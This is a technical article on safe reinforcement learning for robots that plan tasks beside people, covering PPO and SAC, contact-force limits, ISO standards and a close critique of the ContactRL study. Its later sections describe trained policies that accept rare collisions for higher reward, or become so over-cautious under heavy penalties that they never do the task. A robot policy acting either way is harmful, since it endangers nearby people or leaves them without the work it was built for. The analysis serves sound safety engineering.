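# Safe reinforcement learning for robots that plan tasks around people

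## Robot task planners and how reinforcement learning trains them

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that scored higher. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to keep the machine from doing harm, both while it learns and once it is at work. Robots that work beside people are a demanding case. They are also a fairly new one, since factories long kept their robots in cages. Nicola, in *Human-Aware Task and Motion Planning Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes how collaborative robots, which are built to work without a cage, began to change that. But in most installations the robot and the person still kept to separate areas or took turns.

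Sharing the same space at the same time is harder. In *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*, Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm and a person clear blocks from one table into a bin. In one run, the robot's share was six of the twelve blocks. Both worked at once, so the person's arms kept passing through space that the robot needed.

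A *task planner* chooses the robot's next task or skill, such as which block to pick up, and a *motion planner* finds a path for the joints to carry out that choice. In Liu and colleagues' system, the motion planner keeps checking the path ahead against the tracked position of the person's arms and searches for a new path only when an arm blocks the old one. This helps keep the robot from hitting anyone, but if the task planner has picked a block under the person's elbow, the motion planner can only detour or give up. Choosing a block at the other end of the table would have avoided the conflict. Liu and colleagues therefore left the motion planner as a conventional search algorithm and trained the task planner by reinforcement learning, which led to fewer failed picks than a fixed or random order.

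### The decision problem

Researchers usually write such a problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has five parts. The state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, which at the table means where the person's arms are and which blocks remain. The action $a$ is what the robot does. In Liu and colleagues' planner, the action is a point on the table, and the robot takes the nearest block. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It has to account for whatever the person does in the meantime, so in practice nobody can write it down. The reward $r$ scores each step. The planner gains reward for a cleared block and loses it for choosing a blocked position and for each new path the motion planner had to find. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

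A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The expectation matters for safety because training scores a policy by its average return over all possible outcomes rather than by its worst case.

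"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real robots often violate this assumption. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trained a four-legged robot to walk and found that hardware delays and contact with the ground made the latest sensor reading an incomplete description of the state. They therefore defined the state as the current reading plus the past five readings and actions.

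### Training the policy network: PPO and SAC

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. Many robot experiments in this field use one of two algorithms.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while and records what happened. For each recorded action it estimates the advantage $\hat{A}$, which is how much better the outcome was than the average to expect from that state. It then makes the actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less so, going over the same batch several times before it collects a new one. The danger is that repeated passes over one batch push the policy much too far. PPO limits this by tracking the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximising

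$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its previous value does not improve the objective further. On seven simulated robot tasks, with a million training steps each, the clipped version scored 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without clipping, the score was −0.39, largely because the result on one task was far worse than random.

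Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues used for their walking robot, stores past experience and reuses it to train two networks, separate from the policy. Each estimates $Q(s,a)$, roughly the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. SAC uses the lower of the two estimates, because a single network tends to overestimate, and moves the policy toward actions with a high estimate. It also adds a bonus for randomness, which keeps the robot trying different things. At every step the policy receives $r + \alpha \mathcal{H}$, where $r$ is the reward, $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ weights the entropy relative to the reward. Training can adjust $\alpha$ automatically to keep the average entropy above a set minimum.

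PPO needs fresh data for nearly every update, which is manageable when a simulator produces the data. SAC learns more from each step, which matters more on real hardware. Using SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues took 3 hours to train a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve when the network received the valve's position directly. An earlier team had needed 7.4 hours with PPO.

### Task and motion planning

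Robots could plan tasks long before they were trained to do so through learning, and the older methods are still the natural comparison. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) surveys them. A motion planner represents the robot as a single point in a space with one dimension for each joint it controls, so an arm with seven joints becomes a point in seven dimensions. The planner looks for an unbroken curve from the start to the goal that avoids the regions of this space where the robot would be in collision, often by sampling points at random and connecting them. Given enough time, many planners of this kind will almost surely find a path if one exists. They can't determine that no path exists, so a robot sent to an unreachable block may keep searching until it hits a time limit.

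A task planner in this tradition works with symbols. Each action has preconditions (the hand is empty) and effects (the hand holds the pot), and the planner strings actions together until the goal holds. But the choice of actions and the choice of motions depend on each other. In an example from the survey, a robot has to put a pot on a particular burner. The obvious plan is to move to the pot, grasp it, carry it over and put it down. If a kettle is standing on the burner, no grasp or path will make that plan work, and the robot has to move the kettle first. Even details that look minor can matter. Nicola points out that the posture in which a robot picks up one object can make its move to the next short or very long. Task and motion planning (TAMP) therefore searches for the sequence of actions, the grasps and placements, and the paths together.

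Garrett and colleagues treat uncertainty as an extension of the core problem, which they limit to cases where every action has a predictable outcome, the planner knows the complete state of the world, and all objects are rigid with known shapes. A person at the table violates all of these conditions. The longer a plan is, the less likely the person is to behave as it assumed, and the robot sits idle while a new one is computed. This is Nicola's main reason for using a learned policy, because the slow computation happens beforehand and the robot only has to evaluate the policy to choose its next action while working. However, a policy gives only the next step, so an engineer can't review the whole sequence before the robot moves, as they could with a written plan.

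### Options: skills as single choices

A robot acts on several time scales. Its motors may take a new command many times a second, while picking up a block lasts several seconds. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) extended the MDP to cover actions of both lengths. Most methods for learning on several levels still use their framework, according to Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*.

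An *option* is a skill that can run for several steps until its stopping condition is met. Formally, it is a triple $(I, \pi, \beta)$. The set $I$ contains the states in which the robot may start the skill, $\pi$ is the policy that picks the low-level actions while the skill runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the skill stops on reaching state $s$. For an option that opens a door, $I$ contains the states with a door, $\pi$ reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and $\beta$ becomes 1 when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. In these terms, a task planner trained by reinforcement learning is a *policy over options*, which picks an option, waits for it to finish, and picks again.

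Waiting for an option to end can be unsafe. Once the high-level policy has chosen "pick up the red block", it makes no further choice until the option ends, and if $\beta$ does not depend on whether a hand is present, a hand entering the workspace will not end it. The framework allows a better design. For example, Sutton and colleagues describe an option for a robot arm that also stops when something unexpected takes the arm outside the situations its policy covers. They also show that a robot can get more reward than planned by interrupting an option when another choice has become better.

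### Large pre-trained models

Newer systems replace some or all of these parts with models first trained on very large collections of text, images or robot recordings. A *language-model planner* is a large language model that replaces the task planner, turning an instruction such as "clear the table" into a sequence of skills for the robot. A *vision-language model (VLM) agent* is a general image-and-text model that takes in images from the robot's camera and controls the robot by calling movement tools, such as a command to drive forward or close the gripper. A *vision-language-action model (VLA)* turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, often without a separate task planner. Developers usually train a VLA on recorded demonstrations first and can then continue with reinforcement learning. The VLA is then the policy, and everything above about reward and return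 applies to it.

### Unstructured environments

Garrett and colleagues contrast homes, hospitals and building sites with the structured setting of a factory, where a robot has few interactions and an engineer can specify its behaviour directly. Their example is a robot that cooks a meal for an elderly resident and brings it to them. The robot may have to open cupboards and take things out to reach a bowl, and the right actions vary so much between kitchens that no one could write them all down.

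Four things make an environment unstructured in this sense. It contains objects that no one listed in advance. Its layout changes. The robot sees only part of it at any moment, because cupboard doors, furniture and its own arm block its view. And it contains people, whose movements no one can script. People are probably the hardest of these to deal with, because they respond to the robot. Nicola observes that people do the same job in different orders according to preference, that they and the robot try to keep out of each other's way, and that they may switch tasks because of what the robot has just done.

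Experiments rarely include all four. In Liu and colleagues' tabletop experiment, the blocks had printed markers for a camera to detect and nothing was piled or clustered, so the person was the main source of uncertainty. Good results in that setting are evidence that a robot can cope with a person's arms, but they are little evidence of how it would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Trial and error near people

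A learning robot finds out that an action is bad by taking it, or by taking one similar enough for the network to generalise. At the start of training it moves more or less randomly, and SAC keeps rewarding it for varying its behaviour. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a physical robot to walk in about 400 attempts over two hours. When it fell, someone had to set it upright again, and enough falls would eventually have damaged it. The team also had to add penalties to the reward for pitching too far and for stretching the front legs under the body, since these were the most common ways of failing. With a person in reach, the failures a robot learns from could injure someone. Some researchers, including Ascari and colleagues, therefore count unsafe events over the whole of training as well as measuring how well the finished policy performs.

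Even a fully trained policy can still hit people, because training maximizes expected return. Suppose that clearing a block gives a reward of 1, colliding with the person gives a penalty of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A direct route takes five steps and a detour takes seven, so the discounted reward for the block is about 0.951 by the direct route and 0.932 by the detour. If the direct route hits the person once in a thousand times, the collisions lower its expected return by only about 0.01. Its return is still higher than the detour's, so a perfectly trained policy will take it and hit the person about ten times in ten thousand picks. An engineer could raise the penalty, but would first have to know that it was too low.

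An action can also create danger that only appears later. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates toward a green light. Nothing is wrong at that moment, but if the light turns red, the car may not have enough distance left to stop. A robot may also encounter states that never occurred in training, where the policy network's output is not guaranteed to be sensible.

This is partly why most training takes place in simulation, where a collision does no harm and the robot can start again at once. The other reason is time. If each pick took ten seconds, the million steps that Schulman and colleagues allowed for each of their tasks would take about 116 days. A task planner may need far fewer, but even ten thousand picks would keep a person at the table for 28 hours, and the robot would be most erratic at the start. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to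 walk without any simulation, and believed they were the first to do this with deep reinforcement learning on a robot of that kind. Liu and colleagues took the more usual course and trained their task planner in Gazebo, a robot simulator, before running it on a real arm with a stereo camera to track the person.

However, a simulator also needs a model of how a person moves. Liu and colleagues modelled the person's arms as cylinders and spheres, and drew their positions from a bell curve whose centre changed between episodes. Over time, these arms cover the whole table, but they don't react to the robot. A real person might pull back or reach for the same block. Recordings of real people would give more lifelike movement, but they wouldn't react to the robot either.

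## What safety requires of a robot near a person

Before training a safe policy, an engineer has to decide what the robot must avoid, and researchers mean different things by "safe". Some mean that the robot never touches the person. Others allow contact as long as it causes no pain, or at least no injury. The word can also refer to the outcome of the task, because a robot can move harmlessly and still put someone in danger, for example by gently handing a kitchen knife to a toddler.

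Ruling out contact makes some tasks impossible. In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) had a robot help a person put an arm through a sleeve. The armhole is small, so the robot has to stay close to the arm, and a planner that must avoid every collision may freeze. They therefore count the robot as safe if it either avoids a collision or keeps the impact harmless.

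Deciding which contact counts as harmless is partly a value judgment. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask whether safety should mean freedom from injury alone or also from pain and discomfort, and what a stationary robot could do to stay "safe" if someone runs into it. They also point out that a robot nobody switches on would trivially meet the standards. A safety figure therefore means little without a measure of how much work the robot did.

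Limits on contact do not cover every danger, such as that of a knife. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine someone asking a home robot for a "nice and toasty" bath, which could scald the person without the robot touching them. In a factory, an engineer checks the job for such dangers before the robot starts. The introduction to ISO 10218-2, the industrial robot standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), contrasts the hazards of a small hot metal bolt with those of a large box of paper tissues. A home robot that accepts any spoken request has to recognise such hazards itself, and researchers have begun to test this ability with household examples.

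### Speed and separation monitoring

To prevent contact with a moving robot, engineers use *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot stops before a person can reach it. In the simplest version, a light curtain surrounds the workspace and the robot halts when anyone crosses it. A less restrictive version tracks the person and calculates the distance the robot needs to stop in time. Engineers commonly assume that a body part approaches at up to 1.6 m/s, so if detecting the person and braking take half a second, the person can cover 0.8 m. The distance must also include the robot's own travel during that time and the sensors' error.

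The most precise version computes *reachable sets*, all the places the person and the robot could each reach within a given time, under stated limits on speed and error. The robot keeps moving as long as the two sets do not overlap, which lets it work as close as about 0.2 m from a person.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues measured how much work a robot loses to speed and separation monitoring in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). They recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and replayed the recordings next to a simulated arm that moved back and forth over the same table. When a fixed rule stopped the arm whenever any body part came within 1.17 m of its base, the arm made only 6.8% of the movement it would otherwise have made. With reachable sets, the figure was 59.2%, and in a trial with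 a real arm and a live user it was 55.9%. Speed and separation monitoring seems workable where people mostly walk past, but at a shared table the robot spends much of its time waiting.

### Power and force limiting

*Power and force limiting* allows a moving robot to touch someone, as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for that part of the body. Many of the limits in use go back to a study at the University of Mainz, which Zanella and colleagues describe. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began.

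Those measurements are for slow, sustained pressure. A collision starts with a short impact, and ISO sets limits at least twice as high for the first half-second because tissue tolerates a brief load better. There is less evidence on impacts, since most studies have covered only pinching or clamping, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024). The limits may also be slightly too high to prevent pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) found that pain began below the limits, though subjects could bear pain until somewhere above them. Very few of the subjects who reached their maximum had even minor bruises. A robot that keeps to the limits may therefore still hurt some people slightly, but blunt contact at that level is unlikely to injure them.

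The half-second also matters for design. Thumm and colleagues point out that a robot that stops when it feels a touch reacts too late to do much about the first spike of force. Stopping mainly prevents the robot from continuing to press. To reduce that first spike, the robot must already be moving slowly enough when it makes contact.

How slow follows from a simple model in which two masses collide with a spring between them:

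$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}\, v^2 \;\le\; \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

The left side is the energy that goes into the tissue when a robot of effective mass $m_R$ hits a body part of effective mass $m_H$ at relative speed $v$. The right side is the energy the tissue can absorb before the force reaches its limit $F_{\max}$, if the tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$. The robot's effective mass is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact, and it depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact.

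For a blunt contact with the hand, the energy limit is 0.49 joules, about the energy of an apple that has fallen half a metre. A hand has an effective mass of about 0.6 kg, and the arm in Thumm and colleagues' collision tests had one of about 4.3 kg, so the arm may hit a hand in open space at up to 1.4 m/s. A hand flat on a table cannot recoil, which makes its effective mass practically infinite. The collision energy then depends only on the arm's mass and speed, and the permitted speed drops to 0.48 m/s.

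### Clamped and free contact

In a clamped (or *constrained*) contact, the body part is caught between the robot and a surface, or between two parts of the robot. In a free (*unconstrained*) contact, it can move away. Thumm and colleagues use the following energy limits, in joules, for a blunt robot surface and for a sharp metal edge:

| Body part | Blunt surface, clamped or free | Edge, clamped | Edge, free |
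|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Most of the limits for blunt contact vary by a factor of about three between body parts, and the face is far more sensitive than the rest. The limit for a clamped edge is the same for every body part because it comes only from tests on the small rear claws of pigs' feet, which stood in for human fingers, so applying it to the chest or the face is an assumption.

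Thumm and colleagues report that safe contact forces are up to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamped contact, but the factor of 20 is not a measured ratio of forces. Later in the same paper they give it as a ratio of impact speeds, 5 to 20 times, and energy grows with the square of speed. In the experiment they cite, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) swung a weighted pendulum with metal edges into pigs' feet 720 times. The masses and speeds that caused injury were "more than double" those in an earlier clamped test. They declined to compare the forces because the two experiments had used different sensors. In the table, the energy limit for an edge against a hand rises about nineteenfold when the hand is free, while the limit for a blunt surface doesn't change. It seems safe to conclude that clamping makes sharp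 contact much worse.

The angle of impact also affects the risk of injury. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 glancing impacts on pigs' feet. The injury rate was 11% at 45 degrees and 19% at a steeper 70 degrees, and the specimens withstood more than twice the energy that earlier tests had allowed for a head-on blow. The thresholds are fifth percentiles, so some injuries would still occur below them. The researchers also expect human skin to be no tougher than a pig's, so the limits for people could be lower.

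### The 0.25 m/s rule

The final draft of ISO's 2025 standard included a simpler reduced-speed mode, in which any contact counts as safe while the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues object that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and that the rule assumes blunt surfaces.

An arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg moving at 0.25 m/s has about 0.13 joules of kinetic energy. That is well under the limit for a blunt blow to the hand, slightly over the limit for the face, and more than six times the limit for a hand clamped under an edge. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) notes that ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification on collaborative robots, does not permit sharp shapes on the robot's own surface. However, a robot that prepares food or handles circuit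 boards will carry sharp objects.

The results of the clamped tests are less alarming for light robots. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* that clamped impacts without open wounds seem feasible below 0.5 m/s, and sometimes up to 1 m/s, depending on the mass of the robot and its load. A single speed limit will therefore probably be too high for some robots and needlessly low for others. It also restricts movement. In Thumm and colleagues' simulation, an arm that always kept to 0.25 m/s achieved 38.5% of its unrestricted movement, compared with 64.5% for one that slowed down only when a person was near. Their system, the SARA shield, works out at each moment whether clamping is possible and applies the matching limit.

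### Average, probabilistic and worst-case safety

A limit on contact needs a requirement for how reliably the robot must respect it. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Researchers set requirements of three strengths, which differ in how they treat a rare but severe collision. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 picks a day, and once in 100,000 picks its gripper hits someone's face hard enough to injure them.

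*Safe on average* means that the expected amount of harm stays under a limit. If the engineer counts every contact as 1 and allows one contact per hundred picks, the blow to the face adds almost nothing to the average. If the blow counts as 500 instead, it adds 0.005 per pick, half of the allowance, and the robot can still meet the limit by brushing against people's sleeves less often. An average limit lets the robot offset a severe event with fewer mild ones, which is reasonable for nuisances but poorly suited to injuries.

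*Safe with a stated probability* means that the chance of any violation at all stays under a limit, often written $\delta$. Here the period matters a great deal. Li and colleagues define it over the whole time the robot operates:

$$\Pr[\text{the system is safe at every step}] \ge 1 - \delta$$

They note that many other guarantees apply to each time step separately, which makes them much weaker. At ten steps a second, an eight-hour day has 288,000 steps. If the risks are independent, a one-in-a-million risk at each step gives a 25% chance of at least one violation per day. In the example, the chance of a blow to the face is about 1% in a day and about 92% over a year of 250 working days. The robot would therefore meet a daily limit of 5% but far exceed the same limit over a year.

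Such a guarantee also depends on a model of the person. Li and colleagues assume that a person's movement near the robot follows a fixed rule that depends only on where the person and the robot are. This is plausible when someone makes a single reach toward a goal, but less so when they change their mind halfway. They also assume that the person stays safe once the robot has stopped.

*Safe in every case within stated assumptions* is the strictest requirement. The engineer, or a program running on the robot, checks every movement the assumptions allow and rejects an action if any of them could lead to a violation, however unlikely. The robot in the example fails this requirement unless the assumptions exclude every way the blow could happen. Thumm and colleagues assume, among other things, that the tracking system's error and delay stay within known bounds, that no body part approaches faster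 than 1.6 m/s, that the robot has a map of everything a person could be trapped against, and that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. A person can still get hurt, without the proof being wrong, if the tracker loses sight of their head or they lunge forward.

A collision can exceed the energy limits even when the robot has stopped. A hand that swings into a motionless robot arm at 1.6 m/s carries about 0.77 joules, more than the 0.49 that the limits allow. Even a perfect proof about the robot's movement relies on thresholds that researchers estimated from volunteers or pigs' feet. The proof can show that the energy always stays below the threshold, but whether that energy injures a particular person is still a matter of probability.

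### Standards and law

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the finished installation. ISO published new editions of both in 2025, moving most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2, including those for speed and separation monitoring and for power and force limiting. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot" because it considers only applications to be collaborative. For example, replacing a soft gripper with a blade can make a harmless arm dangerous.

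According to Zanella and colleagues, the contact limits carried over unchanged. They are in an informative annex, which offers guidance, whereas the annex on separation distances is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. ANSI's *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package* still includes the 2016 text of ISO/TS 15066 alongside the new editions.

None of the headings in Part 2 mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. Its requirements cover the whole application, including the task program, so they presumably also cover a learned policy that replaces the program. ISO also sets performance requirements for safety functions such as speed monitoring and protective stops. The easiest way to comply is probably to keep the neural network out of those functions. The policy then proposes a movement, and a separately tested function can slow or stop it.

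None of this applies in a home, because ISO excludes household products, healthcare, service robots that the public can reach, and any setting open to the public or to people other than working adults. Robots in homes and care settings come under ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, which ISO is revising after 12 years. The proposed revision covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different scenarios of use, but it sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). In the same article, technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that these omissions are a problem.

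Nearly every method described so far relies on stopping the robot, but a humanoid robot that balances on two legs may fall over if it loses power. ISO is drafting a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, which it lists as a committee draft. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. This standard, too, will apply only to industrial sites.

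Unlike ISO standards, which are voluntary, the EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is binding law. It is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. If a component performs a safety function and its behaviour evolves through machine learning, the manufacturer needs an outside body to assess it. A control system of this kind must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. These rules clearly apply to a safety check that keeps learning while the robot works, but it is less clear how they apply to a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. A learned task planner that performs no safety function does not need outside assessment under this rule, even though its choices affect how often a person's hand is under the gripper.

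## Penalties for unsafe behaviour in the reward

The simplest way to train a robot away from harm is to subtract points for it. At each step the engineer replaces the task reward $r$ with

$$r' = r - w\,c$$

where $c$ records harm, for example 1 when the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is a weight that the engineer fixes before training. PPO, SAC or any other standard algorithm can then run unchanged, which is much of the method's appeal.

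### The price of a collision

Suppose a robot can carry a part to a bench by a detour or by a shortcut past someone's chair. The detour earns a return of 10. The shortcut is quicker and earns 12, but the robot hits the person once in 100 runs. With a penalty of $w$ per collision, the shortcut's expected return is $12 - w/100$, which equals the detour's return when $w$ is 200. A perfectly trained robot always takes the shortcut if $w$ is lower, just as the block-clearing robot took its direct route, and always takes the detour if $w$ is higher.

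The weight therefore determines how much risk of harm the robot will accept for a given gain in reward, and the engineer can't set it sensibly without knowing how often the collision happens and how much the robot gains by risking it. If the shortcut led to a collision only once in 10,000 runs, the robot would take it at any penalty under 20,000. If an engineer later raised the reward for speed so that the shortcut earned 14, the break-even penalty would double to 400. A penalty of 250 would then no longer keep the robot on the detour, even though the safety term hadn't changed.

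A high enough penalty also has to appear in the training data to affect what the robot learns. There is a 37% chance that 100 runs of the shortcut include no collision, which makes the shortcut look two points better than the detour. With a penalty of 300, the shortcut is worth 9 points on average, one less than the detour, but each run scores either 12 or −288. Estimating the average to within a point therefore takes about 3,600 runs, including some 36 collisions. If collisions were 100 times rarer and the penalty 100 times larger, it would take about 360,000 runs.

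*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the same problem in self-driving cars, where most of the training data contribute almost nothing to safety because crashes and near misses are rare. One way to avoid this problem is to penalise something that varies on every run, such as the force of a touch.

### ContactRL: a penalty on force

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. They penalised the force on the hand rather than contact itself, because a gripper can hardly pick up such objects without touching the skin, and a penalty on contact would train the robot to stay away. They set the limit at 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

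The policy receives the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity, and its action is a small displacement of the gripper. Training used SAC in a simulator, where a flat half-kilogram plate stood in for the hand. The reward has four terms:

- **Reach:** a bonus of 500 when the gripper reaches the object, and before that a penalty equal to its distance from the hand.
- **Safety:** 0 without contact, and $50 - F$ on contact, where $F$ is the force on the hand in newtons.
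- **Jerk:** a penalty for abrupt changes in step size.
- **Proximity:** a term meant to encourage long steps far from the hand and short ones near it.

Mulkana and colleagues write the safety term as a reward below the 50-newton limit and a penalty above it, but both formulas simplify to $50 - F$, where $F$ is the contact force in newtons. The term therefore falls at the same rate on both sides of the limit. With the final safety weight of 2, each additional newton subtracts two points, which other rewards can still outweigh. A touch at 10 newtons earns 580 points from the first two terms, and a touch at 60 newtons earns 480. Even a touch at 200 newtons earns 200, which is better than never reaching the hand.

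The team then varied the weights and ran 1,000 simulated episodes for each version. With the reach term alone, the robot exceeded the force limit in 52% of attempts. Adding the safety term with a weight of 1 reduced this to 13% without slowing the robot down. A weight of 2 made the robot's movements overly cautious, but the team kept it and added the jerk and proximity terms. This final version exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of attempts, with a median peak force below 10 newtons. The drop from 13% to 0.2% therefore followed two changes, a doubled safety weight and the addition of two terms that don't measure force. Because a weight of 2 was too high without those terms but worked well with them, a weight that suits one project may not suit the next.

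Mulkana and colleagues also compared ContactRL with CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, two algorithms that keep harm out of the reward and try to hold its expected amount under a limit:

| Method | Successful picks | Mean time | Mean force | Violations in 1,000 episodes | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.90 N | 1 | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.09 N | 7 | 2.41% |
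| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.77 N | 1 | 0.20% |

The violation counts and percentages in the last two columns do not agree. One violation in 1,000 episodes is 0.1%, and seven are 0.7%. No other shared total fits either, since one violation is 0.20% of 500 episodes and seven are 2.41% of about 290. If the counts are right, the safety advantage over CPO is weaker than it looks, because two equally safe methods would produce a split at least as uneven as one to seven about 7% of the time.

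ContactRL had exactly the same violation rate as SAC-Lagrangian but made many more successful picks, in about half the time. The improvement in task performance is useful, but it isn't evidence that a penalty makes a robot safer than a limit does.

### ContactRL's energy shield

When Mulkana and colleagues added random variation to the actions in simulation, the trained policy alone could not guarantee safe contact. For the real robot, they added a shield that checks each command before the arm carries it out. The shield smooths the commanded velocity and then computes the kinetic energy $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, with $m$ set to 0.93 kg. If the energy would exceed 0.30 joules, the shield scales the velocity down without changing its direction, which limits the speed to about 0.80 m/s. The team derives this rule from a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach the edge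 of its safe states.

They argue that the energy limit also keeps the force under 50 newtons, but this holds only if the contact is soft enough. In the spring model behind the contact limits, the peak force is $\sqrt{2kE}$ for energy $E$ and stiffness $k$. For 0.30 joules to stay under 50 newtons, $k$ can be at most about 4,200 newtons per metre, so the hand and the gripper together have to give way by at least 12 mm. They are less likely to give way that far when the palm is resting on a table.

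The mass of 0.93 kg is also an assumption, and it seems low for an arm and gripper together, since the arm in Thumm and colleagues' collision tests had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg. If the true mass were 2 kg, the kinetic energy at the same speed would be about 0.65 joules.

The energy limit also does not prevent slow pushing. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out that commanding a robot to a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces. ContactRL controls the arm by position, and an arm that is barely moving has almost no kinetic energy, so the shield would let it keep pressing.

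### The trials with people

Twelve people took part in the real trials. The robot took five objects from each person's palm, three times in each of two positions, for a total of 360 trials. The peak force stayed below 10 newtons in every trial, less than a fifth of the limit, and below 7 newtons in 95% of them. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest forces and the cube the lowest.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the robot. The team had told participants to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to complete the pickup. They had reason to adjust, because in 30 separate reaching tests the gripper's height was off by 4.2 cm on average, and only half of the reaches came within 1 cm of the target. Mulkana and colleagues say the adjustments did not affect the force measurements. But a person who moves a hand to meet the gripper also influences how hard the two touch,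 and a distracted person might not do it so gently.

The shield was active throughout, so the trials don't test the penalty by itself. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests correspond to eight participants rather than 12, which suggests that the analysis left some people out. Even if the trials were independent, 360 trials without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.8%, four times the rate reported in simulation.

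### Over-caution

When the penalty's weight is too high, the robot may stop doing its job. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the paper that introduced CPO, tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot. With a weight of 1, the robot earned a high reward but behaved very unsafely. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Any useful value lay between the two, and an engineer would have had to find it by retraining the robot repeatedly.

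In *Trajectory First* (2025), researchers deliberately raised the collision penalties far too high in a manipulation task that involved pressing a button. Policies trained with Domino, an existing method, never touched the button, and their return was close to zero. The researchers' own method, which first searched for whole trajectories that already scored well, still pressed the button under the same penalties.

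So pressing the button was still worthwhile even with the larger penalty. The first method never learned this, presumably because its clumsy early attempts were penalised so heavily that avoiding the button seemed better.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A penalty can also be attached to the wrong quantity. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three ways a reward can be wrong. It can give the right goals the wrong weights, measure a goal badly, or measure it over too narrow a range of situations. Changing the penalty's weight fixes only the first.

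Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars. The policy could not observe the pillars' size or exact position, though their usual position was the same in every episode. The reward included a penalty for each step inside a pillar and a small penalty for every step. It did not otherwise depend on how far the arm stayed from the pillars, so the shortest path was best, and the trained arm passed within 9.6 mm of a pillar on average.

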